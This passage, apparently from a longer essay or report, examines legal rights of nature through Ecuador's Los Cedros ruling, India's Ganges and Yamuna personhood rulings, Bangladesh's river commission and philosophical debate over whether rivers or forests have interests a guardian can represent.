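"High risk" overstates the danger to species in the last row, which conservationists rank below the threatened categories. The table also lists no critically endangered frogs or toads, although the text of the ruling names three. Neither point matters much, since the other rows still total 125 species and scientists had hardly studied some groups, such as bats.

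A bigger gap is that all this evidence concerned what lives in the forest. The judges acknowledged that nobody had produced a technical study of how mining would affect the forest.

The majority dealt with this gap through Article 73. It read the article as requiring the state to step in when an activity risks serious and irreversible harm and scientists are uncertain about its effects. The extinction of a species found nowhere else is irreversible. The judges found the effects uncertain because the forest was complex, some of its species had not yet been described, and studies were missing.

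ENAMI replied that precaution was the wrong principle. Ecuadorian law separates it from prevention, which applies when people already know an activity's effects and how likely they are. According to the company, the effects of mining were well known, officials had applied the rules meant to control them, and early exploration had done no damage anyway. (Government inspectors had in fact found a trail about 1.5 kilometres long, wider in places than the permit allowed, with roughly 100 square metres cleared.)

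The majority replied that the company and the ministry bore the burden of proof. If the effects were so well known, they should have been able to show that the project wouldn't cause irreversible harm, but they had given the Court no specific evidence of this. The ministry should therefore have refused the permit.

### Seven votes, but not for one argument

On 10 November 2021 the judges ruled for the forest by seven votes to two. Inside Climate News' *Ecuador's High Court Affirms Constitutional Protections for the Rights of Nature* reported two abstentions, but the Court's record lists two dissents, and both dissenting judges wrote opinions.

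Four of the seven judges in the majority wrote separately to disagree with part of the reasoning, and three of those four thought that Article 73's precautionary requirement didn't apply at all.

Karla Andrade and Daniela Salazar argued that scientists already know that medium- and large-scale mining damages cloud forests. Only a study of this particular project was missing, and if that counted as scientific uncertainty, every unassessed project would be uncertain too. They also found it contradictory to say that the studies didn't exist, that they were impossible, and that the company had failed to hand them over. They objected that the ban was permanent even though research might one day remove the uncertainty behind it. Both would have stopped the mine under the prevention principle, as would Alí Lozada, who wanted judges to weigh the known harm against the reasons for mining.

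The dissenters objected to more than the choice of principle. Teresa Nuques thought that a protective action was for violations that had already happened, not for risks, and that the majority was judging officials by standards it had just invented. She also accused it of stretching the ban on mining in protected areas to places the constitution doesn't list. Carmen Corral thought the ruling moved too far from human needs towards "extreme ecocentrism".

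The three concurring judges seem to be right about Los Cedros itself. It is strange to base a ban on uncertainty about the damage when almost everyone in the case agreed that large mines damage forests. But the majority's approach helps later claimants more. Someone who wants to defend a little-known forest can show that it is rich in species and fragile, and the company then has to produce the studies.

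Companies understandably dislike the Los Cedros ruling. The lawyer Gustavo Prieto argues in *The Los Cedros Forest has Rights* (Verfassungsblog, 2021) that a firm near a complex ecosystem might now have to prove its entire industry harmless, with judges as the final authority on the science. He also asks who holds the rights. Two months earlier the Court had recognised the rights of mangroves in general, but here it recognised those of one forest within its official boundary. The ruling partly addresses the first point, because precaution applies only to serious and irreversible harm and judges must keep their measures proportionate, but it doesn't really settle who holds the rights.

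### What the Court ordered

The Constitutional Court of Ecuador upheld the cancellation of the environmental registration and the water permits. It also gave these orders:

- Nobody may mine or carry out any other extraction in the forest.
- ENAMI and its partners must stay out, remove anything they built there, and replant what they cleared at their own expense.
- Within six months, the environment ministry must start work on a management plan with nearby communities, local governments and scientists.
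- Within a year, the ministry must revise its rules on permits for extractive projects.
- The Ombudsman's Office, a public body that defends constitutional rights, must inspect the forest regularly and report to the Court.

The case passes all three of Stone's tests. The municipality sued on nature's behalf, the judges took into account the injury to the forest itself, and most of the orders benefit the forest.

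But someone has to carry out those orders for years, and the forest has no guardian to do so. The Court divided a guardian's work between two existing bodies. It told the Ombudsman's Office to monitor compliance and the environment ministry to look after the forest, although it had just found that the ministry had violated the forest's rights. It did not set up a fund to pay for this work.

### The forest since the ruling

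Inside Climate News reported that Cornerstone insisted it had obtained every permit and consulted local people, and that it talked of submitting a new application. But the mine did not go ahead, which is the ruling's clearest success.

Looking after the forest has been harder. The Ombudsman's provincial office reported to the Court on the management plan in December 2022 (Defensoría del Pueblo, *Informe sobre el cumplimiento del plan participativo*, 2022). Researchers at New York University checked compliance with each order. They visited the forest in October 2022 and May 2024, reviewed documents, and interviewed people responsible for enforcement (NYU MOTH Program, *Implementing the Rights of Nature*). Their report, *The Impact of the Rights of Nature* (2024), concludes that the government, scientists, campaigners and international bodies must all "redouble their efforts" to carry out the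 ruling.

The Daily Climate's *Ecuador's forest win sets global precedent for nature's legal rights* mentions continuing worries about illegal activity and nearby industry. A court order is fairly effective against ENAMI, an organization with a known address and a general manager, but much less effective against people who enter a remote forest unnoticed to cut timber.

Money is also short. The campaign group RIC raised $15,000 from the public for repairs to the forest's research station, including a new footbridge, according to its *Los Cedros*. RIC describes the work as part of the management plan that followed the ruling. Donors are therefore paying for some of what a fund like the Whanganui's could cover.

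### Vilcabamba, Machángara and the record in court

Ecuador's first successful rights-of-nature case, in 2011, was also a clear victory followed by poor compliance. A provincial government widening a road had dumped rock and soil into the Vilcabamba River, and two American residents with land downstream sued on the river's behalf. The provincial court in Loja ruled for the river, held that the government had to prove its roadworks harmless, and ordered a clean-up and a public apology. The government did the clean-up poorly, and the residents had to go back to court.

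In July 2024 a court in Quito ruled that the city had violated the rights of the Machángara, a river that carries much of the capital's untreated sewage. Members of the Kitu Kara, an Indigenous people of the area, had brought the case. The judge ordered the city to clean up the river, and the city appealed. The cleanup is a much bigger job than cancelling a mining permit, because a city of more than two million people can't stop producing sewage, and someone has to pay for treatment plants.

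In *Can Rights of Nature Make Development More Sustainable?* (2017), the political scientists Craig Kauffman and Pamela Martin compared how 13 of these Ecuadorian lawsuits arose and how judges handled them, to explain why some succeeded and others failed. Ten succeeded. Low-profile local disputes such as Vilcabamba tended to succeed, while a challenge to Mirador, a huge copper mine that the national government strongly supported, failed. Politics and judges' familiarity with the new rights explained much of the difference.

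Thirteen cases are too few for firm conclusions, and "success" here means a favourable judgment, so Vilcabamba counts as a success. The pattern has changed since then. Los Cedros was a highly political case, and the state mining company lost. Grijalva dates the shift to 2019, when the Constitutional Court began to develop these rights seriously. He discusses six of its rulings, on river diversions, mangroves, the Aquepi and Monjas rivers, Los Cedros, and a monkey named Estrellita.

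Lower courts have followed this precedent, though they haven't always gone as far. In March 2023 the provincial court that had heard the Los Cedros appeal revoked the licence of another ENAMI project because the impact study hadn't properly listed the species at risk. According to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, a database of such cases, the court stopped the mining only until ENAMI consulted people again and produced a better study. The ruling may therefore only delay mining in that forest.

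### The position since 2025

In 2025 President Daniel Noboa's government merged the environment ministry into the ministry for energy and mining. Confirmado's *Ecuador, el país con más visión medioambiental, está bajo ataque* (2025) lists this among several threats to the country's ecosystems, along with the opening of more land to mining. The duties the Court gave the environment ministry in Los Cedros have presumably passed to a ministry that also promotes mining.

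Noboa also proposed reducing the rights of nature, according to CuencaHighLife's *The most environmentally imaginative country on earth is under assault*. The government's best chance of doing so was a new constitution, but in a referendum on 16 November 2025, more than 60 percent of voters voted against calling an assembly to write one. The 2008 articles therefore remain in force.

Ceballos (2026) argues in *El duro precio del extractivismo en Ecuador* that the country's economy still depends on oil and minerals from new areas, which makes the constitution's promises harder to keep.

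### Should anyone be able to speak for nature?

The main objection to open standing is that claimants, unlike a guardian, owe no duty to nature. A claimant under Article 71 can sue for private reasons, argue the case badly, or lose interest after winning.

The state can also be the claimant. In 2011 the interior ministry invoked the rights of nature against small-scale gold miners in northern Ecuador. A judge granted the measures it asked for, and soldiers and police destroyed the miners' machinery. The miners were polluting rivers, so the claim wasn't false, but the government chose whom to bring it against. At the time, it was preparing to open large industrial mines.

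Defenders of open standing reply that a single guardian is easier to capture. Los Cedros strongly supports their argument. The government wanted the mine, and both defendants were part of the state. If a minister had appointed the forest's only representative, quite possibly nobody would have sued. Even choosing a permanent guardian outside the national government would be awkward, since one municipality defended nature in Los Cedros and another was the polluter on the Machángara. The merger of the environment ministry also supports their argument, because a government can reorganise an office much more easily than it can silence everyone who might sue.

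The gold-mining case is also weaker evidence against open standing than it seems. The government could have acted against illegal miners under ordinary law, and an appointed guardian close to the government might have picked the same targets. Open standing lets other people bring the cases the government would rather avoid.

But this reply only covers who can start a case, so it doesn't help a forest that nobody has noticed. Los Cedros had a research station and scientists who had spent years counting its species, and most places have neither.

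Letting anyone enforce nature's rights also assumes that people can speak up safely. Paz Cardona (2026), in *Ecuador*, reports on opponents of a mine at Las Naves who face criminal charges while troops occupy the area. One farmer takes a long detour to get home, carries spare clothes and avoids calling his family by day because his phone is tapped. People who defend nature in Ecuador have a right to sue, but they lack the protection that members of Te Pou Tupua get from holding an office.

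A current dispute over the Jambato harlequin toad raises a further problem. People thought the toad was extinct in Ecuador until a child found a surviving population near the Andean town of Angamarca in 2016. Brookshire (2026) writes in *What does it mean to give nature rights?* that residents were delighted at first, but then work began on a road upgrade without proper environmental safeguards. According to National Geographic's *This Toad Is Fighting for Survival—and It Has a Lawyer* (2026), the road serves about 7,000 people and is too narrow for heavy trucks or for getting patients to a hospital quickly at night.

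A sensible compromise may well exist, such as a different route or a protected stretch of stream. Te Pou Tupua could negotiate such a deal for the Whanganui, at least where a builder needs the river's land. In Ecuador nobody has clear authority to accept a deal on the toad's behalf, and anyone who dislikes the terms can try another lawsuit. This protects the toad from a guardian who might betray its interests, but it also means no one can promise the people of Angamarca that the dispute is over.

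## The Ganges and Yamuna: a court names state officials as guardians

Since at least the 1870s, Indian courts have dealt with owners that cannot act, because a Hindu deity can own property. When someone gives land or money for the worship of a god, the deity becomes the owner, and a human manager called a shebait looks after the gift. In March 2017, two judges in the Himalayan state of Uttarakhand relied on this doctrine to declare the Ganges and one of its main tributaries, the Yamuna, legal persons, and appointed senior officials as their guardians. Less than four months later, the state persuaded the Supreme Court of India to suspend the ruling.

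### A god as landowner

In *Mohd. Salim v. State of Uttarakhand* (2017), the Uttarakhand High Court quoted the main cases on deities at length. In 1875 the Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for British India, held that property belongs to an idol only "in an ideal sense". Somebody has to possess and manage the property, and that person may do whatever the idol's service and the preservation of its property require, at least as freely as the manager of an infant heir. Under Edward I, English judges had reasoned in much the same way that a church is always under age and should not lose its inheritance because its guardians were negligent.

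This is the arrangement in Kurki's example of the infant who owns property, except that a deity never comes of age. Indian courts have extended the comparison to taxes and court fees. In 1969 the Supreme Court held that the state can tax an idol through its shebaits. Kurki calls a similar view of the infant's property tax a confusion. In 1972 a judge in Allahabad held that a deity can sue as a pauper, without paying the court fees in advance.

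A shebait may use an endowment only for the donor's purpose. But the office often passes down through a family, and a shebait's interests can conflict with the deity's. The leading case on such conflicts is *Pramatha Nath Mullick v. Pradyumna Kumar Mullick* (1925), a dispute over a family idol that reached the Privy Council. The heirs took turns conducting the worship. According to a summary by the legal publisher Tax Management India, one heir moved the idol during his turn, and another objected that an 1888 deed forbade this.

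The Privy Council held that a court must respect the idol's own will about where it stays. A shebait normally conveys that will to the court, but here the shebaits were fighting each other. The judges therefore wanted the court to appoint a "disinterested next friend" for the idol. (A next friend conducts a lawsuit for a party who can't, such as a child.) They set aside the lower courts' decrees and sent the case back to have the next friend appointed and a scheme for the worship drawn up.

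Later judges had to decide when an outsider may act for a deity. In one judgment on Indian Kanoon, a database of case law, the shebait was the person accused, and the judge remarked that nobody could expect him to sue himself. In another case on Indian Kanoon, a woman had made herself a deity's next friend, and her opponents argued that only a court could appoint one. The Supreme Court was less strict in 1967, when it let a worshipper sue for an idol whose manager had sold its property. Indian law on deities falls between Stone's appointed guardian and Ecuador's open standing, because one person normally speaks for the deity but someone else can take over if that person has a conflict of interest.

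In November 2019 the Supreme Court limited the doctrine in *M. Siddiq v. Mahant Suresh Das*, its judgment on a site in Ayodhya that many Hindus regard as the birthplace of the god Ram. A mosque had stood there until a crowd tore it down in 1992. A retired judge had sued in 1989 as next friend of two plaintiffs, the god and the birthplace itself. The Court accepted the god as a legal person and refused to accept the land. If the land were a person, nobody could own it, and every rival claim would fail before a court had weighed it, including claims based on long possession. (The Court still awarded the site for a temple, and ordered the authorities to provide five acres elsewhere for a mosque.)

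Although the Ayodhya case did not concern rivers, the judges' reasoning poses a problem for the argument that a river becomes a legal person because people hold it sacred. A river is a place as well as a goddess, and farmers, towns and power companies all have claims on it.

### Squatters, a missing board and two rivers

In 2014, Mohammad Salim sued over people who had built on government land by the Ganges. He used public interest litigation, which lets a person bring a case about a public wrong without having been harmed personally. The case also concerned the Ganga Management Board. The law that separated Uttarakhand from Uttar Pradesh in 2000 required the central government to set up this board with members from both states, but it still had not done so sixteen years later.

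In December 2016 the High Court gave officials twelve weeks to evict the encroachers and the central government three months to form the board. It also banned mining in the riverbed and flood plain. By 20 March 2017 the encroachers were still there and the board had not been formed. An official from the central water ministry told the court that neither state was cooperating. The judges called this "a sign of non-governance" and ordered the district magistrate of Haridwar to carry out the eviction within seven days or face suspension.

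The judges then turned rather suddenly to legal personhood, which their December orders had not mentioned. They found that the two rivers were losing their very existence and that this called for extraordinary measures. They cited the rivers' place in Hindu worship and two articles of the Indian constitution that ask the state and citizens to protect the environment. They also said that the country needed the board for irrigation, water supply, hydropower, navigation and industry. Most of these uses involve taking water out of a river or putting something into it, so they are a little odd in a paragraph leading up to the river's personhood.

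The Uttarakhand High Court declared the Ganges, the Yamuna and all their tributaries and streams legal persons, with the "rights, duties and liabilities of a living person". It invoked its *parens patriae* jurisdiction, the power to protect those who cannot protect themselves. It named three officials to act *in loco parentis*, or in a parent's place: the director of Namami Gange, the central government's programme to clean the Ganges; the chief secretary of Uttarakhand, the state's top civil servant; and the advocate general, the state's top lawyer, who was to represent the rivers in all legal proceedings.

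New Zealand's Whanganui Act received royal assent on the same day. Some of the Indian ruling's wording closely resembles the Act's, including the phrases about spiritual and physical sustenance and communities "from mountains to sea". But the Act also deals with land, debts, taxes, terms of office and permits in dozens of sections, while the Indian judges created their legal persons and named the guardians in two short paragraphs.

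The judges also left a gap in the argument from deities. One of the cases they quoted holds that a sacred image can be a product of nature and need no consecration. That might have let them treat each river as a deity, but they never quite said that it was one. They reasoned that the law creates legal persons to serve "the needs and faith of society", and that society's faith in these rivers needed protecting. But a deity usually comes to court because a donor has given it property, and the shebait's duties are largely about that property, whereas the judges gave the rivers a manager but no property.

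The religious basis also worried some lawyers. Narain (2017), in *Indian Court Recognizes Rivers as Legal Entities*, welcomed the ruling's environmental side but thought that tying it to the Hindu faith was troubling for religious minorities at a time of rising Hindu nationalism. Krishna (2017), in *Aren't Rivers Juristic, Legal Persons And Living Entities?*, supported the ruling but objected to the same passages because people of every faith revere the Ganges, and took Salim's own petition as evidence of this. The judges could have relied on the constitution's environmental articles alone, but they would then have had much weaker precedents for treating a natural object as a legal person.

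### Glaciers, meadows and air

Ten days later the same two judges went much further. Lalit Miglani had sued in 2015 over pollution of the Ganges and won in December 2016, but the court kept the case open to supervise compliance. He now asked the court to give the Himalayas, glaciers and other natural features the same status as the two rivers. The other parties didn't ask for time to file a reply.

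On 30 March 2017, in *Lalit Miglani v. State of Uttarakhand*, the Uttarakhand High Court declared the following to be legal persons: glaciers, rivers, streams, lakes, air, meadows, dales, jungles, forests, wetlands, grasslands, springs and waterfalls. The court's reasons also include the Himalayan ranges, but its order does not. In *Will giving the Himalayas the same rights as people protect their future?*, O'Donnell and Talbot-Jones (2017) made the understandable mistake of describing the court as having recognised the Himalayas.

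The judgment shows other signs of haste. It gives the length of the Gangotri glacier, the source of the Ganges, as 330.2 kilometres, roughly eleven times its real length. The court put the personhood order in a list of directions that begins with tenders for crematoriums, and in the same judgment it told a magistrate to keep beggars off the riverside steps at Haridwar.

The judges also ordered that harm to any of these features be treated as harm to a human being. Stone had specified that rights for trees wouldn't stop people from cutting them down, but the Uttarakhand judges included no such limit. They wrote that anyone who injures a forest or a meadow, even unintentionally, is liable to legal proceedings, which, read literally, covers most farming.

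The judges did improve on the choice of guardians. They added four named people to the three offices from the first ruling: two officials from the national Ganges programme, an academic at a judicial academy, and M.C. Mehta, a lawyer well known for suing the government over pollution. The chief secretary could also choose to bring in up to seven representatives of the public from the state's towns and villages. The two programme officials had attended the hearing for the government, and the judges thanked both by name for their work. The court made no provision for replacing the four named people when they retire or die.

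### Why the state appealed

Uttarakhand took the first ruling to the Supreme Court. According to the legal news site Bar and Bench, the state argued that it was unclear who would have to pay damages to flood victims. This was a natural worry, since floods had killed thousands of people in the state in June 2013. If a river has the liabilities of a living person, a farmer whose house it has washed away might sue it. The river has no money, so the farmer would then try to recover damages from the state officials named as its guardians.

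This objection is weaker than it sounds, because someone who sues over flood damage usually has to show that somebody was at fault, and a river can't be careless. A careless dam operator, or a government that neglects its embankments, could be liable whether or not the river is a person. Still, the state had reason to complain that the judges had created liabilities without saying what they were or who would bear them. New Zealand's Parliament protected the river's representatives from personal liability if they act in good faith, and a similar sentence would have helped here.

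The state's second argument was that the rivers extend beyond its territory. The Ganges flows from Uttarakhand through Uttar Pradesh, Bihar, Jharkhand and West Bengal into Bangladesh. The Yamuna runs through Delhi, whose sewage does much of the damage to it. The High Court had declared both rivers and all their tributaries legal persons, but Uttarakhand's chief secretary can't close a factory in Uttar Pradesh or build a sewage plant in Delhi. According to SCC Online, a legal database, the state concluded that policy on rivers crossing several states is a matter for the central government.

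Krishna calls this objection myopic. By the same logic, he argues, India could not have declared the Ganges its national river, because Nepal and Bangladesh share it. He adds that a dispute over jurisdiction doesn't stop a river from being a person, and that the Supreme Court could settle the administrative conflicts. He is right about personhood, since a company remains a person when it trades across a border. But a company has directors who can act for it in both places. The state's objection is hard to answer as an argument about who the river's guardians should be, which is its main bearing, though it leaves open whether a river can be a person. The judges in *Miglani* seem to have noticed the difficulty, since they limited the guardians' task to features "in the State of Uttarakhand".

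### Are the rivers legal persons today?

The Supreme Court of India heard the state on 7 July 2017 in *State of Uttarakhand v. Mohd. Salim* (2017). Its two-sentence order gives notice of the appeal to the other side and stays the High Court's ruling "in the meantime".

A stay suspends a ruling while an appeal is pending, without deciding whether the ruling was right. In a 1992 case involving a moped manufacturer, the Supreme Court explained that a stayed order still exists but has no effect from the date of the stay, whereas a quashed order no longer exists. The declaration for the Ganges and Yamuna therefore had legal force for 109 days. Nobody has been able to rely on it since, although the Supreme Court could still revive it by dismissing the appeal.

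The Supreme Court of India's *Office Report of Fresh Cases* (2017) listed the state's appeal petitions as pending in November 2017, and there is no sign of a final judgment since.

People have misreported the rivers' legal status in both directions. Krishna complained in September 2017 that the press had presented the stay as a finding that the rivers are not living entities. The Court had made no such finding. The opposite error has lasted longer. A case database run by UNEP, the United Nations Environment Programme, records the High Court's recognition of the rivers as legal persons but doesn't mention the stay. The common statement that the Ganges and Yamuna are legal persons is therefore wrong, at least as far as it rests on the stayed ruling.

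The status of *Miglani* is less clear. The stay applies only to the ruling of 20 March, and the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Uttarakhand (India) High Court Case*, last updated in October 2026, describes the glacier ruling but mentions no appeal. Because *Miglani* covers "rivers", a lawyer could argue that it still makes the stretches of the Ganges and Yamuna inside Uttarakhand legal persons. But the petitioner had asked for equality with those two rivers, and the Supreme Court then suspended their status, so a court might well reject the argument.

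The Supreme Court deals with encroachment on the Ganges without treating the river as a person. In July 2026 it gave the government of Bihar six weeks to clear unauthorised buildings from a stretch of the riverbank in Patna (Shrivastava, 2026, *Supreme Court Directs Bihar Govt To Clear Encroachments Along Banks Of Ganga*). In October it allowed another twelve weeks (Chacko, 2026, *Daily Court Digest*). A court can order an eviction but needs officials to carry it out, a problem Salim had also faced in Haridwar.

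### The advocate general on both sides

Suppose the High Court's ruling were in force and Uttarakhand approved a hydropower dam that would leave a tributary of the Ganges dry for half the year. The advocate general, whose job includes defending the state's decisions in court, would have to represent the river against the dam. The chief secretary heads the civil service that approved the dam, and the director of Namami Gange works for the central government, which may want the electricity.

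The chief secretary and the advocate general also served a state government that the judges had just criticised for failing to cooperate over the management board. The judges told all three guardians to uphold the rivers' status and promote their health, but not what to do if a minister wanted something that conflicted with those duties. The guardians received no budget and no fixed term, and had nobody to report to except, presumably, the court. In *Miglani* the judges noted that the central government had released 8.62 billion rupees (about US$130 million at the time) for sewage plants and other work on the Ganges. The money was for government projects, and the guardians had no separate claim to it.

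In the appeal, the state argued against the rivers' personhood, even though two of the three guardians worked for the state. The record of the hearing on 7 July lists counsel for Uttarakhand and lists the respondent as not present. Nobody appeared for the Ganges or the Yamuna, although the High Court had told the advocate general to represent them in every legal proceeding.

The law on deities already had a remedy for guardians with a conflict of interest. When the shebaits in *Mullick* had interests of their own, the Privy Council wanted a disinterested next friend for the idol. The Uttarakhand judges relied on the same body of law to create the guardians, but didn't adopt this remedy.

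Their choice had some merit, because a chief secretary can order a district magistrate to evict an encroacher, whereas an outsider can only ask. The judges may also have expected to supervise the guardians, as they were already doing with the magistrate in Haridwar, but that works only while the same judges stay interested. Rajiv Sharma, who wrote both rulings, moved to another High Court in 2018. In 2020 he and a colleague there declared Sukhna Lake in Chandigarh a legal person and put all the city's citizens in the place of its parents. This avoids relying on a few officials, but each citizen can easily ignore a duty shared with a million others.

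### Bangladesh appoints a commission

In early 2019, Bangladesh's High Court declared the Turag, a river on the edge of Dhaka, a legal person. A campaign group, Human Rights and Peace for Bangladesh, had brought the case over building and dumping along the river. The court extended the same status to every river in the country and made the National River Conservation Commission, a body that deals only with rivers, their guardian. The judges also wanted the authorities to bar people who encroach on rivers from standing for election or getting bank loans.

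The choice avoids two of the faults in the Indian ruling, because the commission covers the whole country and has no dams or sewers of its own to defend. But it can do little about water that arrives from abroad. The Ganges flows from India into Bangladesh, where people call it the Padma. The river is a legal person in Bangladesh, but the ruling that made it one in India is suspended.

The commission's main weakness was that it could only advise other public bodies, the role Parliament had given it in 2013. It could identify encroachers but had to ask another body to remove their buildings. In 2020 the country's highest court left the rivers' status in place but cut back some of the High Court's other orders. The port authorities demolished thousands of structures along the rivers around Dhaka, in a campaign that had begun just before the High Court's ruling, and the commission listed tens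 of thousands of alleged encroachers across the country. The commission also drafted a law that would have given it enforcement powers, but Parliament had not passed the bill by late 2023.

In September of that year the commission's chairman, Manjur Ahmed Chowdhury, publicly accused a government minister of protecting people illegally dredging sand from the Meghna River. The next month the government cancelled his contract more than a year early.

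## Deciding what a river or forest needs

Illegal dredging was obviously bad for the Meghna, but many of a guardian's decisions are harder to judge. If a dam operator offers to release more water in spring in return for releasing less in autumn, the guardian has to decide whether the trade would be good for the river. A river has no feelings or wants, so the guardian can't ask what it prefers or watch it for signs of pain, as a nurse does with a patient who can't speak.

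### Standards made for people

The guardian of a person usually follows one of two standards. Under "best interests", the guardian chooses whatever would be best for the ward, considering things like health, comfort and family ties. Under "substituted judgment", the guardian tries to decide as the ward would have, based on what the ward used to say and do. The two overlap in practice. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 uses best interests, but whoever decides must also consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings.

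Substituted judgment asks what someone would have chosen, but a river has never made choices that could guide the answer. Courts have still used the standard for people who have never been able to choose. In 1977 the highest court of Massachusetts considered the case of Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old with leukaemia and a profound intellectual disability. The judges asked what he would have chosen and approved withholding chemotherapy, partly because he would have suffered pain and fear without understanding why. He had no opinions about medicine, so the judges relied on how treatment would make him feel.

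The best-interests standard looks more promising, and New Zealand's Parliament used similar words when it required Te Pou Tupua to act in the river's interests. For a child, however, the standard rests on facts such as hunger, pain or attachment to a grandmother. Without such facts, it isn't clear what "interests" refers to.

### Whether a river has interests at all

The philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974), argued that only beings with interests can have rights. He gave two reasons, both relevant to guardians. Representing someone means representing their interests, so nobody can represent a being that has none. A right-holder must also be able to benefit, and a being without interests can't, because it has "no 'behalf' to act in, and no 'sake' to act for".

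Feinberg argued that interests grow out of desires and aims, which require at least rudimentary beliefs. A dog therefore has interests, but he classed the Taj Mahal and a beautiful wilderness as "mere things" that have none. A custodian may have a duty to keep the Taj Mahal in repair, but for the sake of the people who value it. Feinberg also excluded plants and whole species, even species such as elephants whose individual members have interests.

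The philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster replied in 1978 that being alive is enough for something to count morally. He agreed that it must be possible to benefit or harm the thing, but thought a tree plainly meets this condition because it needs sun and water whether or not anyone cares about it. In his view, the capacity for pain evolved in some living things because it helped them stay alive, so it would be odd to require it for moral consideration.

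Goodpaster's argument makes a stronger case for trees than for rivers, because a river contains living things but is not obviously alive itself. He also separated whether something counts morally from how much it counts and whether it has rights, so someone could accept his whole argument and still build a road through a forest.

*The No Interest Argument and the Rights of Nature* (Williams, 2025) defends rights for rivers but finds problems with the argument that an ecosystem has a good of its own because it sustains itself, as an organism does. An ecosystem's stability may be only a by-product of many organisms each sustaining itself, and ecologists now doubt that ecosystems are stable. If having a goal is enough to have a good of one's own, cars and radiators might have one too. *Where Nature's Rights Go Wrong* (2021), by the law professors Mauricio Guim and Michael Livermore, adds that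 some conditions, such as warm water, help a hurricane to "flourish", but nobody thinks that anyone has a duty to provide them.

In 2022 Kurki put Feinberg's conclusion in more legal terms, arguing that a guardian who squanders an infant's money wrongs the infant, but nobody can wrong a river this way because it has no point of view from which things go well or badly. Kurki accepts that the Whanganui Act is valid law and may be worth having for its symbolism, but thinks calling the river a person is a fiction. On this view, those who act for the river really serve the group of people and animals that depend on it. Other arrangements of this type may work like a trust or foundation that represents nobody. Boot (2026) also argues in *Rights of Nature* that rivers and ecosystems are not the sort of thing that can have rights.

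Williams answers with a dilemma. If a right-holder must have interests that matter enough by themselves to put others under a duty, companies, universities and states would lose their rights along with rivers. But if other people's interests can help justify a right, the law could make people owe duties to a river. Journalists, for example, have a right to protect their sources largely because the public benefits from a free press, but the duty is still owed to the journalist.

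The journalist is a weak example, because journalists have their own stake in keeping their sources and the public's interest only adds to that, whereas a river has no stake of its own. Companies suit Williams's argument better, but Kurki can reply that a company is a group of people who pursue goals together. In any case, Williams's argument is about whom the duty is owed to. If a river's rights rest partly on the needs of farmers, eel fishers and future generations, the guardian still has to choose between those needs.

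### Testing Stone's lawn

The guardian's problem is harder than Stone's comparison between a dry lawn and the United States makes it look, because "need" has two meanings, as Feinberg pointed out. A car needs oil to run, though running dry is no misfortune for the car, whereas a child needs a meal because going without one harms the child.

The lawn's need is more like the car's. It needs water to stay green, and its owner is the one who wants it green. Many lawn grasses turn brown in a dry summer and recover when it rains. If the owner also stopped mowing, the lawn would become rough grassland and, in many places, eventually woodland, which a forest's guardian might prefer. Feinberg gives a similar example of a gardener who pinches off dead flowers before they set seed, so that the bush produces more flowers. People say the bush is flourishing, although the gardener has frustrated its natural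 tendency to make seeds.

The other half of Stone's comparison is also weak. Nobody can observe what the United States wants, but unlike a lawn, it has officials whom its laws authorize to decide whether to appeal a judgment, and their decision settles the question.

Stone was right about a narrower point, that experts can often tell what a lawn or river needs once somebody has decided that the lawn should be green or the river should have salmon. According to Williams, Stone later found it difficult to apply the ideas of "interest" and "welfare" to nature.

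### Three hundred orangutans and some tigers

A guardian also needs to know where the ward begins and ends. Stone admitted in 1972 that this was a large problem, and Guim and Livermore give an example of how it can change a decision. A proposed sanctuary would protect 300 orangutans and 200 tigers but displace farming, which would endanger 400 tigers elsewhere.

The sanctuary helps 500 orangutans and harms 400 tigers, so it does more good than harm if we count individual animals. If we count species, it helps one and harms one, which is a tie. But if the tigers belong to two subspecies with rights of their own, and both are harmed, the sanctuary does more harm than good. Scientists divide tigers into anywhere from two to nine subspecies or conservation units, so the answer might depend on a classification made for other purposes.

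American officials face a similar question under the Endangered Species Act when they decide whether to treat a population as a separate unit. They can at least refer to the Act's aims, which include conserving genetic resources and biodiversity. Those aims don't always settle the question, but they give officials a reason to draw the line in one place rather than another.

### What laws write down instead

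Lawmakers have mostly avoided the philosophical question of what a river or forest needs by giving guardians and judges other standards to apply. New Zealand's Parliament listed four values for the Whanganui River, and Ecuador's constitution protects nature's cycles, structure and functions.

A law can also use a past or undisturbed state as a baseline. The European Union's Water Framework Directive of 2000 grades a river's ecology by how far it departs from that of undisturbed rivers of the same type. Governments may class some dammed rivers as "heavily modified" and give them an easier target. Officials can instead set a numerical limit. In 2016 the United States and Canada adopted a target of 40 percent less phosphorus entering the western and central basins of Lake Erie than in 2008.

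These substitutes can lead to different orders. Suppose a company finished a dam in 1960. Before that, the river carried 400 cubic metres of water a second in the spring flood and 20 in early autumn, and a native fish bred in the warm shallows that the flood left behind. The dam now releases a steady 80 from the cold bottom of its reservoir. The native fish has nearly gone, while the trout that anglers introduced and the otters that eat them are thriving. (Cold water from Glen Canyon Dam had a similar effect on the fish of the Colorado River.) The dam's licence is up for renewal, and the guardian can ask for changes.

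| What the guardian must protect | What the guardian asks for |
|---|---|
| The river as it was before 1960 | Remove the dam, or run it to copy the old floods and low flows, which would probably cost the river most of its trout |
| The fish that live there now | Keep the steady, cold flow |
| Natural functions and cycles | Keep the dam, but release a flood each spring to move gravel and rebuild the shallows |
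| A minimum flow of 30 cubic metres a second | Nothing, since the dam already releases 80 |

The minimum flow is the easiest standard to check, but it perhaps gives the strangest results, because the undammed river would have fallen below it every autumn. A list of values like the Whanganui's doesn't clearly favour any row. Its idea of one river flowing unbroken from the mountains to the sea counts against the dam, but its idea of communities working together might favour a negotiated spring flood.

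More research wouldn't settle the choice, because a biologist can predict how many trout would survive each option but can't measure whether the river ought to have trout. The 1960 baseline is also hard to justify, since people may have been altering the river for centuries before then, and a warmer climate may have made the old spring flood impossible to restore. Guim and Livermore also point out that a dam that destroys a species' habitat may cut carbon emissions by replacing fossil fuels. A guardian for nature as a whole might therefore want to keep a dam that the river's own guardian wants to remove.

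### The Lake Erie Bill of Rights

In August 2014 officials in Toledo, Ohio, told residents not to drink the tap water, because pollution in Lake Erie had contaminated it with a toxin. The warning lasted nearly three days. Residents spent years campaigning to change the city's charter, and in February 2019 the change passed with about 60 percent of the 16,215 votes cast. The City of Toledo's *Lake Erie Bill of Rights* (2019) gave the lake's ecosystem a right to "exist, flourish and naturally evolve". The city or any resident could sue to enforce it, and businesses and governments that infringed it faced fines.

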